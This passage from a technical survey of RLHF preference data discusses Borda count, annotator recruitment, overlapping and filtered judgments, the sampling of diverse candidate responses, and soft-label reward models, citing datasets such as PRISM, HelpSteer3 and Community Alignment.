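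Having different people vote on the same comparison improves the estimate of the 80% but gives no information about the 10 units. Repeated votes from the same person can provide that information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to rank whole language models by average value. It proves that the number of repeats needed from each person on each task grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average value between two models. However, the proof treats repeated votes as independent draws. People who remember their last answer, or who never waver, will repeat the same vote regardless of how much they care.

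Developers could also ask people to rate responses and fit the reward model to the ratings, so that its scores in theory converge to the average value. That requires everyone to use the scale in the same way, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that even one person's ratings can be inconsistent.

### The incentive to misreport

Under Borda count, voters can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the table above, B wins although 60% of people like A best. If some of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, A's Borda count stays the same, but B's win rate against C drops. Once a little more than 10% of all annotators do this, which is fewer than one in five of A's supporters, B's Borda count falls below 60% and A takes first place.

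A training procedure is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other annotators do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts this definition from economics, along with a looser version that allows a small gain from misreporting.

Hired annotators are unlikely to exploit the weakness. They rarely know how others vote, each has little influence, and most have no stake in the result. An organised group that sends feedback through a public chatbot has more reason to try. People who care about the outcome would also have a reason to lie if they gave ratings, because they could exaggerate their scores to influence it.

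### Whether average benefit is the right target

A developer might reasonably prefer what Bradley–Terry training already does. Voting counts each person equally without comparing one person's feelings with another's. The sum in the grant example relies on that comparison, because it assumes that a unit means the same to a rich student as to a poor one. A response that most people find acceptable is also a sensible default for a product with millions of users.

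Giving weight to strong preferences also has dangers. If 1% of users would each gain 100 units from a hateful answer and the other 99% would each lose 1 unit, the hateful answer scores higher on average, by 0.01 units per user. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

Average benefit also ignores how the benefit is shared. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's values instead of adding them ranks the first response higher. Shirali and colleagues use the average as their target, but they regard the choice as a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

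These are good reasons not to treat every departure from the average as a mistake. They are weaker as a defence of Borda count, which can fail to rank first a response that most people prefer to every alternative, and whose ranking can change depending on which other responses are in the dataset.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues do aim for average benefit, and prove that anonymous votes are enough to rank responses by it under some extra assumptions. Their method, the sign estimator, changes only the loss. The usual loss depends on the size of the gap between two scores. Theirs depends only on which response has the higher score, so training looks for the ranking that agrees with as many votes as possible. (In practice they use a smooth approximation, because a loss that jumps between two values is hard to minimise.)

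The main assumption is that people's values are spread symmetrically around the average, so for each person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. The method also assumes that each person's votes include some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and that exact ties in average value practically never occur. If two responses had the same average value, the votes would split evenly because of the symmetry. If the average value of one response then rose, its vote share would rise above half. So under these assumptions the majority always favours the response with the higher average value.

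This is consistent with the impossibility result, that no method works for every population. The sign estimator works only for populations that meet its assumptions, and each counterexample violates one of them. In the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, people's values are symmetric but nobody wavers. If people wavered as in the Bradley–Terry model, B would get 61% of the votes in the first population and 39% in the second, enough to tell the two apart. In the proof by Gölz and colleagues, people do waver, but a small minority with intense preferences makes the population asymmetric.

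Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 43,834 pairs of responses with 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's answers to a long survey. The estimator reduced disagreement with the group's average preferences from about 12% of pairs to 8%, even though nothing forced the simulated people's values to be symmetric. But the simulated people differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair, and real annotators may differ in less symmetric ways.

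Symmetry is plausible for matters of taste such as length or tone, where people lean both ways to a similar degree. It is much less plausible when a few people need something that the rest can do without. On the grant question, 80% of users are 2.2 units below the average and 20% are 8.8 units above it, so the sign estimator would also give the top rank to leaving the information out.

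## Recruiting annotators and recording overlapping judgments

The results on Borda count and average benefit assume unlimited votes from the population that a model will serve. In practice, votes come from the people a developer recruits. The developer also decides how many people judge each comparison, how many comparisons each person judges, and which details to keep in the dataset.

### Who is asked

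Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants. They matched their British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The participants are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all speak English.

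NVIDIA recruited annotators for their expertise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. Relying on specialists is a sensible way to find out whether a program works, but a poor way to find out how much explanation ordinary users want with it, since specialists may want less.

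Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and recommend a standard survey correction called poststratification. Suppose 80% of annotators are under 40, but only 60% of users are. If 70% of the younger annotators and 40% of the older ones prefer response A, the raw vote share is 64%. Weighting the two age groups by their share of users lowers it to 58%. The correction works only if the dataset records the relevant traits and contains enough people from each group. PRISM, for example, has no participants who speak no English, so weighting cannot recover their preferences.

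### Overlap and depth

Preference judgments can be arranged in a grid with a row for each annotator and a column for each comparison. Overlap is the number of annotators who judge the same comparison, so increasing it adds entries to a column and shows how a group of people divides over one pair of responses. Increasing depth, the number of comparisons that each person judges, adds entries to a row and shows what one person tends to prefer.

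Soft labels require many people to judge the same items, as do tests of distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each response that must be checked against real vote shares. Learning a separate reward function for each person or group requires many judgments from each one. For example, if someone picks the shorter response 70% of the time, 19 comparisons will typically give an estimate between about 50% and 90%, which barely rules out their having no preference about length. With 67 comparisons, the range narrows to roughly 59% to 81%.

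Collecting many judgments from each annotator is useful only if the dataset also records who made each one. Anthropic's HH-RLHF holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each. But it doesn't link comparisons to annotators, so nobody outside the company can analyze them by person.

The table compares the main public collections, including two not mentioned earlier. DICES (2023) gathers several people's opinions on whether each chatbot conversation is safe. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare messages written by AI agents with access to private information, such as emails and calendars.

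| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Judgments per comparison | Judgments per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 27,172 | 1 | 19 (median) |
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and screened experts | About 10,000 | 4 | – |
| HelpSteer2 | Hired through the company Scale AI | About 12,000 | 3 to 5 | – |
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400, from 77 countries or regions | 40,476 | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | About 19 kept (mean) |
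| DICES | Recruited for diversity | None, only safety ratings | Several per conversation | – |
| Community Alignment | 3,603, from 5 countries | 233,319, counting each person's judgment separately | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | 67 (median) |
| PrivacyAlign | 599, through Prolific | 1,350 | 2 to 6 | About 6 (mean) |

PRISM has no overlapping judgments because its participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues wanted to see what different people would choose to discuss, and they asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. The dataset therefore covers topics that matter to its participants, but when two of them prefer different kinds of answer, the reason may be only that their prompts differed.

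Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, combines both designs. Its annotators judged responses to shared prompts and to prompts of their own. After the first turn of a conversation, each annotator wrote the next message, so only first turns can overlap. The 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators account for at least 25,820 judgments, or 11% of the total.

Four people judged every pair in MultiPref, and three to five judged every pair in HelpSteer2, so Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, make too broad a claim as worded when they call Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompt. They exclude DICES because that dataset covers only safety. Zhang and colleagues, who released the individual votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also mention a 2023 dataset with several judgments per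 comparison, built on artificial prompts. Community Alignment differs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in having more people per shared prompt, drawn from five countries, and dozens of other judgments from a typical annotator.

### Ties and strength

MultiPref's annotators could call a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) deliberately left out that option in *HelpSteer2-Preference* when they collected direct comparisons of HelpSteer2's responses. Annotators had to call one response slightly better, better or much better, or declare both invalid. The researchers wanted them to look for small differences rather than avoid choosing.

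There is some evidence that this worked. The same annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and when two responses received equal scores, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A tie button might have hidden those preferences. However, 22% of all pairs ended with an overall preference of zero because annotators chose opposite sides, and some of those splits probably reflect indifference.

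PRISM records the strength of preferences more finely. Participants placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They also accept that people use sliders inconsistently.

Labels such as "much better" have a similar problem. In HelpSteer3, annotators hired through Scale AI mostly gave clear verdicts, while those hired through Translated more often gave slight preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to judge more strongly. The prompts also differed between the two groups, so the cause is uncertain. But if the hiring company affects the answers, one group in a pooled dataset can seem to have stronger preferences than another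 only because it was trained differently.

Recording how strongly annotators prefer one response over another can still improve a reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to this strength, and accuracy on RewardBench rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. When a dataset records only the choice, researchers have to infer strength from patterns in the votes, as Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) do in *MixDPO*.

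### Profiles and reasons

An anonymous number links each PRISM rating to a profile of the participant, which includes their age, gender, education, religion and country, and a short description of their values in their own words. Researchers can use the profiles to test whether a disagreement follows group lines, or to reweight the sample. They can also use the number to remove one person's judgments if those turn out to be careless.

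Written reasons can help explain a split vote. Community Alignment includes them for 44% of comparisons, and HelpSteer3 annotators were asked to explain every judgment in one or two sentences. If one annotator writes that a response is too long and another praises its detail, their disagreement is probably about taste. If one of them describes something the response doesn't contain, that annotator probably made a mistake.

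Reasons have been less useful as direct training material. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to write the annotators' reasons before naming the better response. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, against 90.0% for a version that only named the winner. Tamber and colleagues had more success giving an AI judge the human reasons for two earlier responses to a prompt, which made its verdicts on new responses to the same prompt more reliable.

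### Overlap that disappears before release

Filtering can remove disagreement from a dataset even when several annotators judge each pair. For both HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept only the three most similar judgments on each pair, then dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points on the scale from −3 to 3.

Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The three closest judgments, −2, −2 and −1, pass the test, and their rounded average is −2. This leaves out both annotators who preferred the second response, so a 3 to 2 split appears as a unanimous preference for the first.

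In HelpSteer2-Preference, the weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments. It rose to 0.843 after this filter, and to 0.878 after the researchers also removed pairs with an average near zero. HelpSteer3 has a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering. The filtered figures measure agreement only among the remaining judgments, so comparing them with MultiPref's raw 0.268 doesn't show that NVIDIA's annotators had more similar tastes.

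The filter works for its purpose, which is to train a reward model that picks one winner. The best model trained on HelpSteer3 reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests this ability, about 10 points above earlier models. But the filter removes the judgments that matter most for studying a preference distribution.

PrivacyAlign loses some disagreement by stopping collection early. For its training set, Tamber and colleagues collected at least two judgments per pair and asked more people only when there was no clear majority. This saves effort if the goal is a majority label. But when a population is evenly divided, the first two people agree half the time, and collection may then stop with the pair looking unanimous. If three people always voted, they would all agree only a quarter of the time.

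### An experiment with raters, scales and disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how several of these choices affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer, for example, as someone who believes in patriarchy.

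About three people rated each response, and for 85% of responses they did not all choose the same point on the five-point scale. This figure counts a split between "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement, so it is not comparable with the 39% for MultiPref.

Ali and colleagues report that some differences in ratings tracked gender, race and politics. Men had 18% lower odds than women of rating a response as toxic. The odds of rating a response as emotionally aware were 44% higher for Black participants than for white participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals. These changes in odds correspond to smaller differences in the share of people giving a rating. If half of women would call a response toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of white participants would call a response emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

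Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 1.

| What varied | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rater group | Women against men | Toxicity lower by 0.035 |
| Rater group | Liberals against conservatives | Emotional awareness higher by 0.049 |
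| Rater group | White against Black participants | Emotional awareness higher by 0.046 |
| Rating scale | Five points; three points; two points | Toxicity cut by 0.242; 0.225; 0.198 |
| Treatment of disagreement | Every rating kept | Toxicity cut by 0.242 |
| Treatment of disagreement | Average rating | Toxicity cut by 0.229 |
| Treatment of disagreement | Majority label | Toxicity cut by 0.158 |
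| Treatment of disagreement | One rater's answer | Toxicity cut by 0.146 |
| Treatment of disagreement | Unanimous ratings only | Toxicity cut by 0.039 |

The group effects are small but statistically significant. They do not show that one group gives better feedback, because the AI judge's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of the liberal and white raters.

The scale result comes from comparing ways to process the same ratings. Everyone rated on a five-point scale, and the researchers merged categories afterwards. The two-point version also dropped every neutral answer. People given only two options might have answered differently.

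Ali and colleagues' main claim is that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity 53% more than majority voting. However, keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many training labels. When three people choose among five answers, they often pick three different ones. The researchers broke such ties at random, so their majority label was often one rater's opinion, which would explain why it did hardly better than using a single rater. With only two options, three votes always produce a real majority. The unanimous version probably did badly because it had too little data, with only about 260 of the 1,761 responses qualifying.

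The average rating is the most informative comparison because it used one label per response, as the majority version did, yet worked almost as well as keeping every rating. This is good evidence for using all the ratings, but weaker evidence for preserving disagreement, because an average of 3 could mean that every rater was neutral or that half strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. The study measured how toxic the models were and did not test whether they reflected the spread of opinion.

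### Careless raters and sincere dissenters

Disagreement between annotators is worth keeping only if their answers are sincere. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits, some for failing questions that told them which answer to select, others for finishing in under five minutes or giving the same rating throughout. Tamber and colleagues used a language model to flag vague written reasons, reviewed the annotators who were flagged often, and deleted everything from those they judged careless. Both methods check for effort, so someone with an unusual opinion and a clear reason for it should pass. NVIDIA's filter is based on the opinion itself, so it removes sincere dissent as readily as misclicks.

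When a chatbot's users serve as annotators, it is difficult to check how much effort they make. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, but OpenAI cannot choose the user's question or make anyone repeat a judgment. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often than not, while users who click at random will choose them about half the time.

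Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which an attentive user prefers the stronger model, and let $\eta$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Then

$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a random clicker 50%. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of how attentiveness varies across users. It then estimates each user's attentiveness from their votes, updates the overall estimate to match, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. The developer then discards the votes of the least attentive users.

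Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Attentive votes were generated with a reward model, and careless votes were random. They trained a language model on votes from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained version. At $\mu = 0.74$, filtering raised this win rate from 60% to 64%, while filtering by users' true attentiveness raised it to 67%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference.

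Votes alone cannot always show how attentive a user is. A fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.6$ picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with $\mu = 1$ and an attentiveness of 0.2. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for all users. They suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons judged by engineers or language experts.

Under that assumption, the method can misclassify a user with unusual preferences as careless. Suppose the stronger model writes longer answers, and one user prefers short ones. If that preference offsets the stronger model's advantage, the user picks each model half the time and gets an attentiveness of zero. A user who picks the stronger model only 15 times in 50 also gets zero, because the formula doesn't allow for rates below one half. Someone clicking at random would pick it that rarely only about 0.3% of the time,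 so this user almost certainly has a real preference. The simulation could not reveal this problem because all its attentive users shared one reward model and none had unusual tastes.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a user who always clicks the longer answer without reading will look attentive if the stronger model tends to write more. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, which would help when people simply ask about different subjects.

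Collecting many votes from each user also helps identify careless annotators. If a user's choices split evenly between the two models but favour the shorter answer 85% of the time, that user is not clicking at random. A developer could check whether some of a user's votes predict the rest before discarding any of them. A consistent pattern doesn't prove careful reading, since a user could always click the longer answer without reading either one, but the lack of a pattern is better evidence of carelessness than disagreement with the majority.

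### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI's early papers reported that most comparisons received a single label, and HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt. NVIDIA has been more open about overlap, publishing how many people judged each pair, which companies hired them and how it filtered the results. It also used HelpSteer2 to train its own reward models. Meta released Community Alignment for research, and the dataset does not show how Meta collects data for its products.

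Outsiders know much less about recent commercial models. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that, after 2022, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists for human annotation. Feedback from a chatbot's users is unlikely to add many overlapping judgments, because two people rarely see the same pair of answers to the same question.

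## Choosing the responses that annotators compare

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a developer takes four replies from a model and all four are secular, annotators can only choose among secular replies. Asking 25 people instead of five gives a more precise vote share, but only for those four replies. The votes don't show how many people would have preferred a religious reply, and a reward model trained on them can score one only by extrapolating.

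This example comes from Zhang and colleagues at Meta, who built the Community Alignment dataset. They tested how often the problem arises by comparing what people choose with what models write, then tried a different way of producing the responses.

### People and models on the same prompts

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as how to change a flat tyre, and picked one of four short responses to each.

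In 70% of cases the responses varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values (reason, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). Two responses leaned towards opposite ends of the dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. The same model also wrote the other three, which the researchers selected and labelled by hand.

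A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In every country these scores centred near "balanced" and spread widely in all directions. Countries differed only slightly, perhaps because the prompts were ordinary.

The researchers also had 21 models answer the prompts freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response and scored it on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models favoured both secular-rational and self-expression values. They favoured the same values less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. *Artificial Hivemind* also found that different models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts.

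### How to read the 41%

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models.

The 59% figure leaves out every choice of the default answer, because including it would usually have given the secular or self-expression end two options out of four. But people chose the default often, from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. Since the default generally leaned the way models do, leaving it out removes much of the evidence that people are content with ordinary model answers. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what models write.

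People may have picked the default response for reasons unrelated to values. For the flat tyre question, the default explains how to loosen the lug nuts and jack up the car, whereas the self-expression option calls the job "a meditative process". When the researchers included the default choices, which they had previously left out, people's scores shifted towards self-expression. But a sizeable group in every country still fell on the survival side, and people remained evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values.

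Each person's score is also based on very few choices. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions combined. Excluding the default choices leaves five or six choices, or roughly three per dimension. If everyone had identical tastes and was equally likely to pick any of the three remaining options, 37% of people would score one third or lower after three choices. Some of the spread among people is therefore due to chance, while the models' scores average over all the prompts.

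We can be more confident of the direction of the models' lean than of the 41% figure. The judge matched the researchers' labels on 80% to 84% of pairs for the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% for the survival dimension, depending on the language. Random mistakes would pull the models' scores towards the middle and make a lean look smaller, but a judge that tended to label ordinary chatbot prose as secular could exaggerate it.

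### Asking for four responses together

Developers usually generate candidate responses independently by running the same prompt several times with some randomness in word choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. When the researchers sampled GPT-4o four times on "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four replies began "Of course!" Raising the temperature changed the wording but did not reliably widen the range of values the replies expressed.

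To measure that range, Zhang and colleagues counted how often a set of four responses contained at least one that expressed a given value. With independent sampling, the average across models was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. If each response has the same chance $p$ of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one in four is

$$1 - (1-p)^4,$$

so 15% corresponds to a $p$ of about 4%. At that rate a developer would need 23 responses per prompt to raise the figure to 60%, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer. No annotator will read 23 responses carefully.

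*Negatively correlated sampling* means that including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely to join it. A simple prompt is enough to bring this about:

1. The developer gives one model the user's prompt and tells it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."
2. The model writes all four in a single output. By the time it starts the second, the first is already part of its input, so it can avoid repeating it.
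3. The developer splits the output at the markers between responses and shows annotators four separate candidates.

On the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now produced one reply that offered to talk through the task, another that suggested five minutes of work, and another that defended taking a break. Across all the prompts, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction doesn't mention either value.

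### Whether training improves

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn a preference. They used opening prompts from PRISM, whose participants chose what to discuss, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They compared three sets of candidates: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, negatively correlated samples from the same model, and PRISM's original responses from 21 models.

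A version of the AI judge stood in for the annotators. In each run it chose whichever response best expressed one particular value, such as traditional values. The researchers then adapted Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in four ways:

- Prompt steering puts ten preferred responses into the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.
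- Direct preference optimization trains it on preferred and rejected responses together.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewards new answers that the judge prefers to one from the dataset.

The win rate is how often the judge found the adapted model's answer closer to the target value than the original model's answer was. A rate of 50% means no change. The table averages the published results over the four target values and both model sizes.

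| Method | Independent samples, one model | PRISM's responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| Direct preference optimization | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Using responses from 21 models instead of one barely helped, because the models mostly gave the same kind of answer. When every candidate response is secular, the "most traditional" one differs from the rest by little more than chance wording, so the model being trained has almost nothing to learn from.

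The new samples did better than PRISM's responses in 31 of 32 comparisons, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as holding for every method and value. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model steered towards survival values by prompting, which won 43% of the time with the new samples and 49% with PRISM's responses. Gains were smallest for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured.

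The GRPO comparison is less controlled than the others. The researchers adjusted the penalty for drifting from the original model separately for each dataset, and in six of eight cases they set it higher for PRISM's responses than for the new ones. With a low penalty, models trained on PRISM's responses had ended up answering "no" to almost everything. Direct preference optimization used nearly the same settings throughout, so its rise from 58% to 81% is stronger evidence.

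This judge agreed with hand labels on 86% of test comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Its errors matter less here than in the survey, because the same judge chose the training responses and scored the results, so the experiment tested whether a model could learn that judge's preferences. But each run taught a single preference from one consistent judge, whereas real annotators disagree. The experiment did not test whether varied candidates help a model learn what share of people hold each view.

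### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment from people in the same five countries. 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses. In the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default. In later turns, all four responses were negatively correlated. Annotators had instructions to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want.

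The researchers started from only 1,146 shared English prompts and had them translated, so the 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators presumably include translations counted separately. If so, the annotators of each prompt share a language, which makes the data better suited to studying disagreement within a language than across languages.

The shared prompts also leave out some of the subjects on which people differ most. Llama generated them under instructions to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but those prompts were not shared between annotators.

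Recruitment also fell short of the target. In the full sample, 69% of the Indian annotators were men, and 77% of the Americans had completed post-secondary education. All annotators needed some English because the instructions were in English. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

Varied candidates do not stop large groups from dominating training. Imai and colleagues trained a small Llama model on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, using standard direct preference optimization. With both datasets, the model tended to fit the preferences of smaller education groups less well. They did not compare ways of producing candidates, so they did not test whether the sampling result replicates.

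### Variety or caricature

A model asked for diverse values can only generate its own approximation of how people with those values talk. Some of the survey's options were close to parody. For the prompt "How to do magic?", the survival option recommends protective spells and adds that "Mastering magic is a matter of survival". Someone who cares about a steady income would have little reason to choose that option.

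The adapted models sometimes had the same fault. When the researchers asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, one model trained on the new samples answered as "a budget-conscious consumer" with a family to feed. Another, steered towards traditional values, recommended "listening to our inner wisdom". Inglehart and Welzel's traditional values concern religion, family and authority, and many people who hold them would not recognise their views in that advice. The prompt used for Community Alignment forbids openings such as "From Y perspective", but an answer without such an opening may still be stereotyped.

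*Argument Collapse* (2026), a more independent check on what happens when models are asked for variety, compared their answers on public debates with arguments written by people. When asked for several diverse answers, the models supported the proposition 49.6% of the time, compared with 49.7% for people. But a typical model covered only about half of the main arguments that people made, and 66% of its answers took a strong stance, compared with 76% of the human ones. So a set of candidates can look balanced and still leave out the argument that would have persuaded a particular annotator.

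A larger model may not solve this. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) finds that when models adapt to a user's culture, their responses lose the differences between individuals, and that within a model family, stereotyping increases with size. This evidence is indirect because it comes from generated dialogues about careers and investments, in which the model adapted to one user rather than writing options for many.

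*PLURAL* (2026) takes its variety from real people instead. A language model turns each participant's answers to a values survey into a question for a chatbot, a reply the participant is expected to prefer and a reply they are not. This ties each preference to an individual, but nobody has chosen between the two replies, and the survey answers may not predict which one the person would choose. When Zhang and colleagues asked people about everyday chatbot replies, countries hardly differed on the dimensions that separate them in the World Values Survey.

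The positive result is also limited to those two dimensions, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier study provides some support for choosing them. About 200 people per country wrote the replies they wanted, and these dimensions stood out. But people also disagree about length, and asking for responses with diverse values may not produce both a short answer and a long one.

### How often each kind of response appears

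Since a Borda count depends on the alternatives, adding new kinds of response can also change how training ranks the old ones. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this for identity preference optimization, a relative of direct preference optimization that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. The trained policy gives response $i$ a probability

$$\pi(i) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\, \exp\Big(\beta \sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}\Big),$$

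where $P_{ij}$ is the chance that a person prefers $i$ to $j$, $\mu_j$ is the share of candidates that are response $j$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly votes move the policy away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The sum is the average win rate of $i$ against whatever the developer chose to sample. Chen and colleagues assume that every response has some chance of being sampled, which is exactly what fails when all the candidates are secular.

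In the earlier example, A is the divisive favourite, B the compromise and C the weak option. If the policy starts out giving all three the same probability, A ends up ahead of B only when C makes up less than a quarter of the candidates. When C makes up more than that, B comes first. But if votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the order is the same no matter how the candidates are sampled.

Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling scheme always ranks first a response like A, which wins a majority against every rival. For any given population, some scheme does, and the schemes in their proof sample popular responses more often. Negatively correlated sampling includes rare views more often than sampling by popularity would, which helps a developer discover who holds them but can distort the ranking. The developer can correct for this after annotators vote by weighting comparisons differently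 in training.

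## Learning from vote shares: soft labels and reward distributions

The simplest way to train a reward model on several votes per comparison is to keep the Bradley–Terry model and train it on the vote shares. A more ambitious option is to have the model output a distribution of scores for each response, so that it can distinguish a response everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate.

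### Soft labels

Suppose $n$ annotators vote on responses A and B. Let $v_i$ be 1 if annotator $i$ prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let $p = \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$ be the model's predicted probability that A wins. The average loss over the individual votes is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\big[v_i \ln p + (1 - v_i)\ln(1-p)\big] = -\big[\bar{v} \ln p + (1-\bar{v})\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the vote share for A. The right-hand side is the soft-label loss, so training on a vote share amounts to training on every vote separately. If the vote is 4 to 1 and the model predicts 70%, both calculations give 0.526. The two methods differ only in weighting: a comparison with five votes counts five times when each vote is a separate example, and once when it has a soft label.

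Soft labels improve on majority labels because they keep the minority's votes. But they share a weakness with training on every vote. The Bradley–Terry model that Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote was at least as confident about comparisons where annotators disagreed as about those where they agreed.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels from the same votes. In six runs with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, soft labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench four times. The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, soft labels had the better score in five of the six runs, once by only 0.0001. The larger model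 scored 0.234 after training on MultiPref's soft labels and 0.275 after training on its majority labels, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%.

A Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by moving two scores closer together. An even split gives equal scores, whether nobody sees a difference between the responses or half the annotators strongly prefer each one. The model can then fail to fit comparisons with a third response. Suppose a divisive response A and an uncontroversial response B split the vote evenly, but B beats a weaker response C 92% of the time and A beats C only 63% of the time. If each response has a single score, no set of scores can reproduce all three results, because equal scores for A and B imply equal chances of beating C.

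### Scores with a mean and a spread

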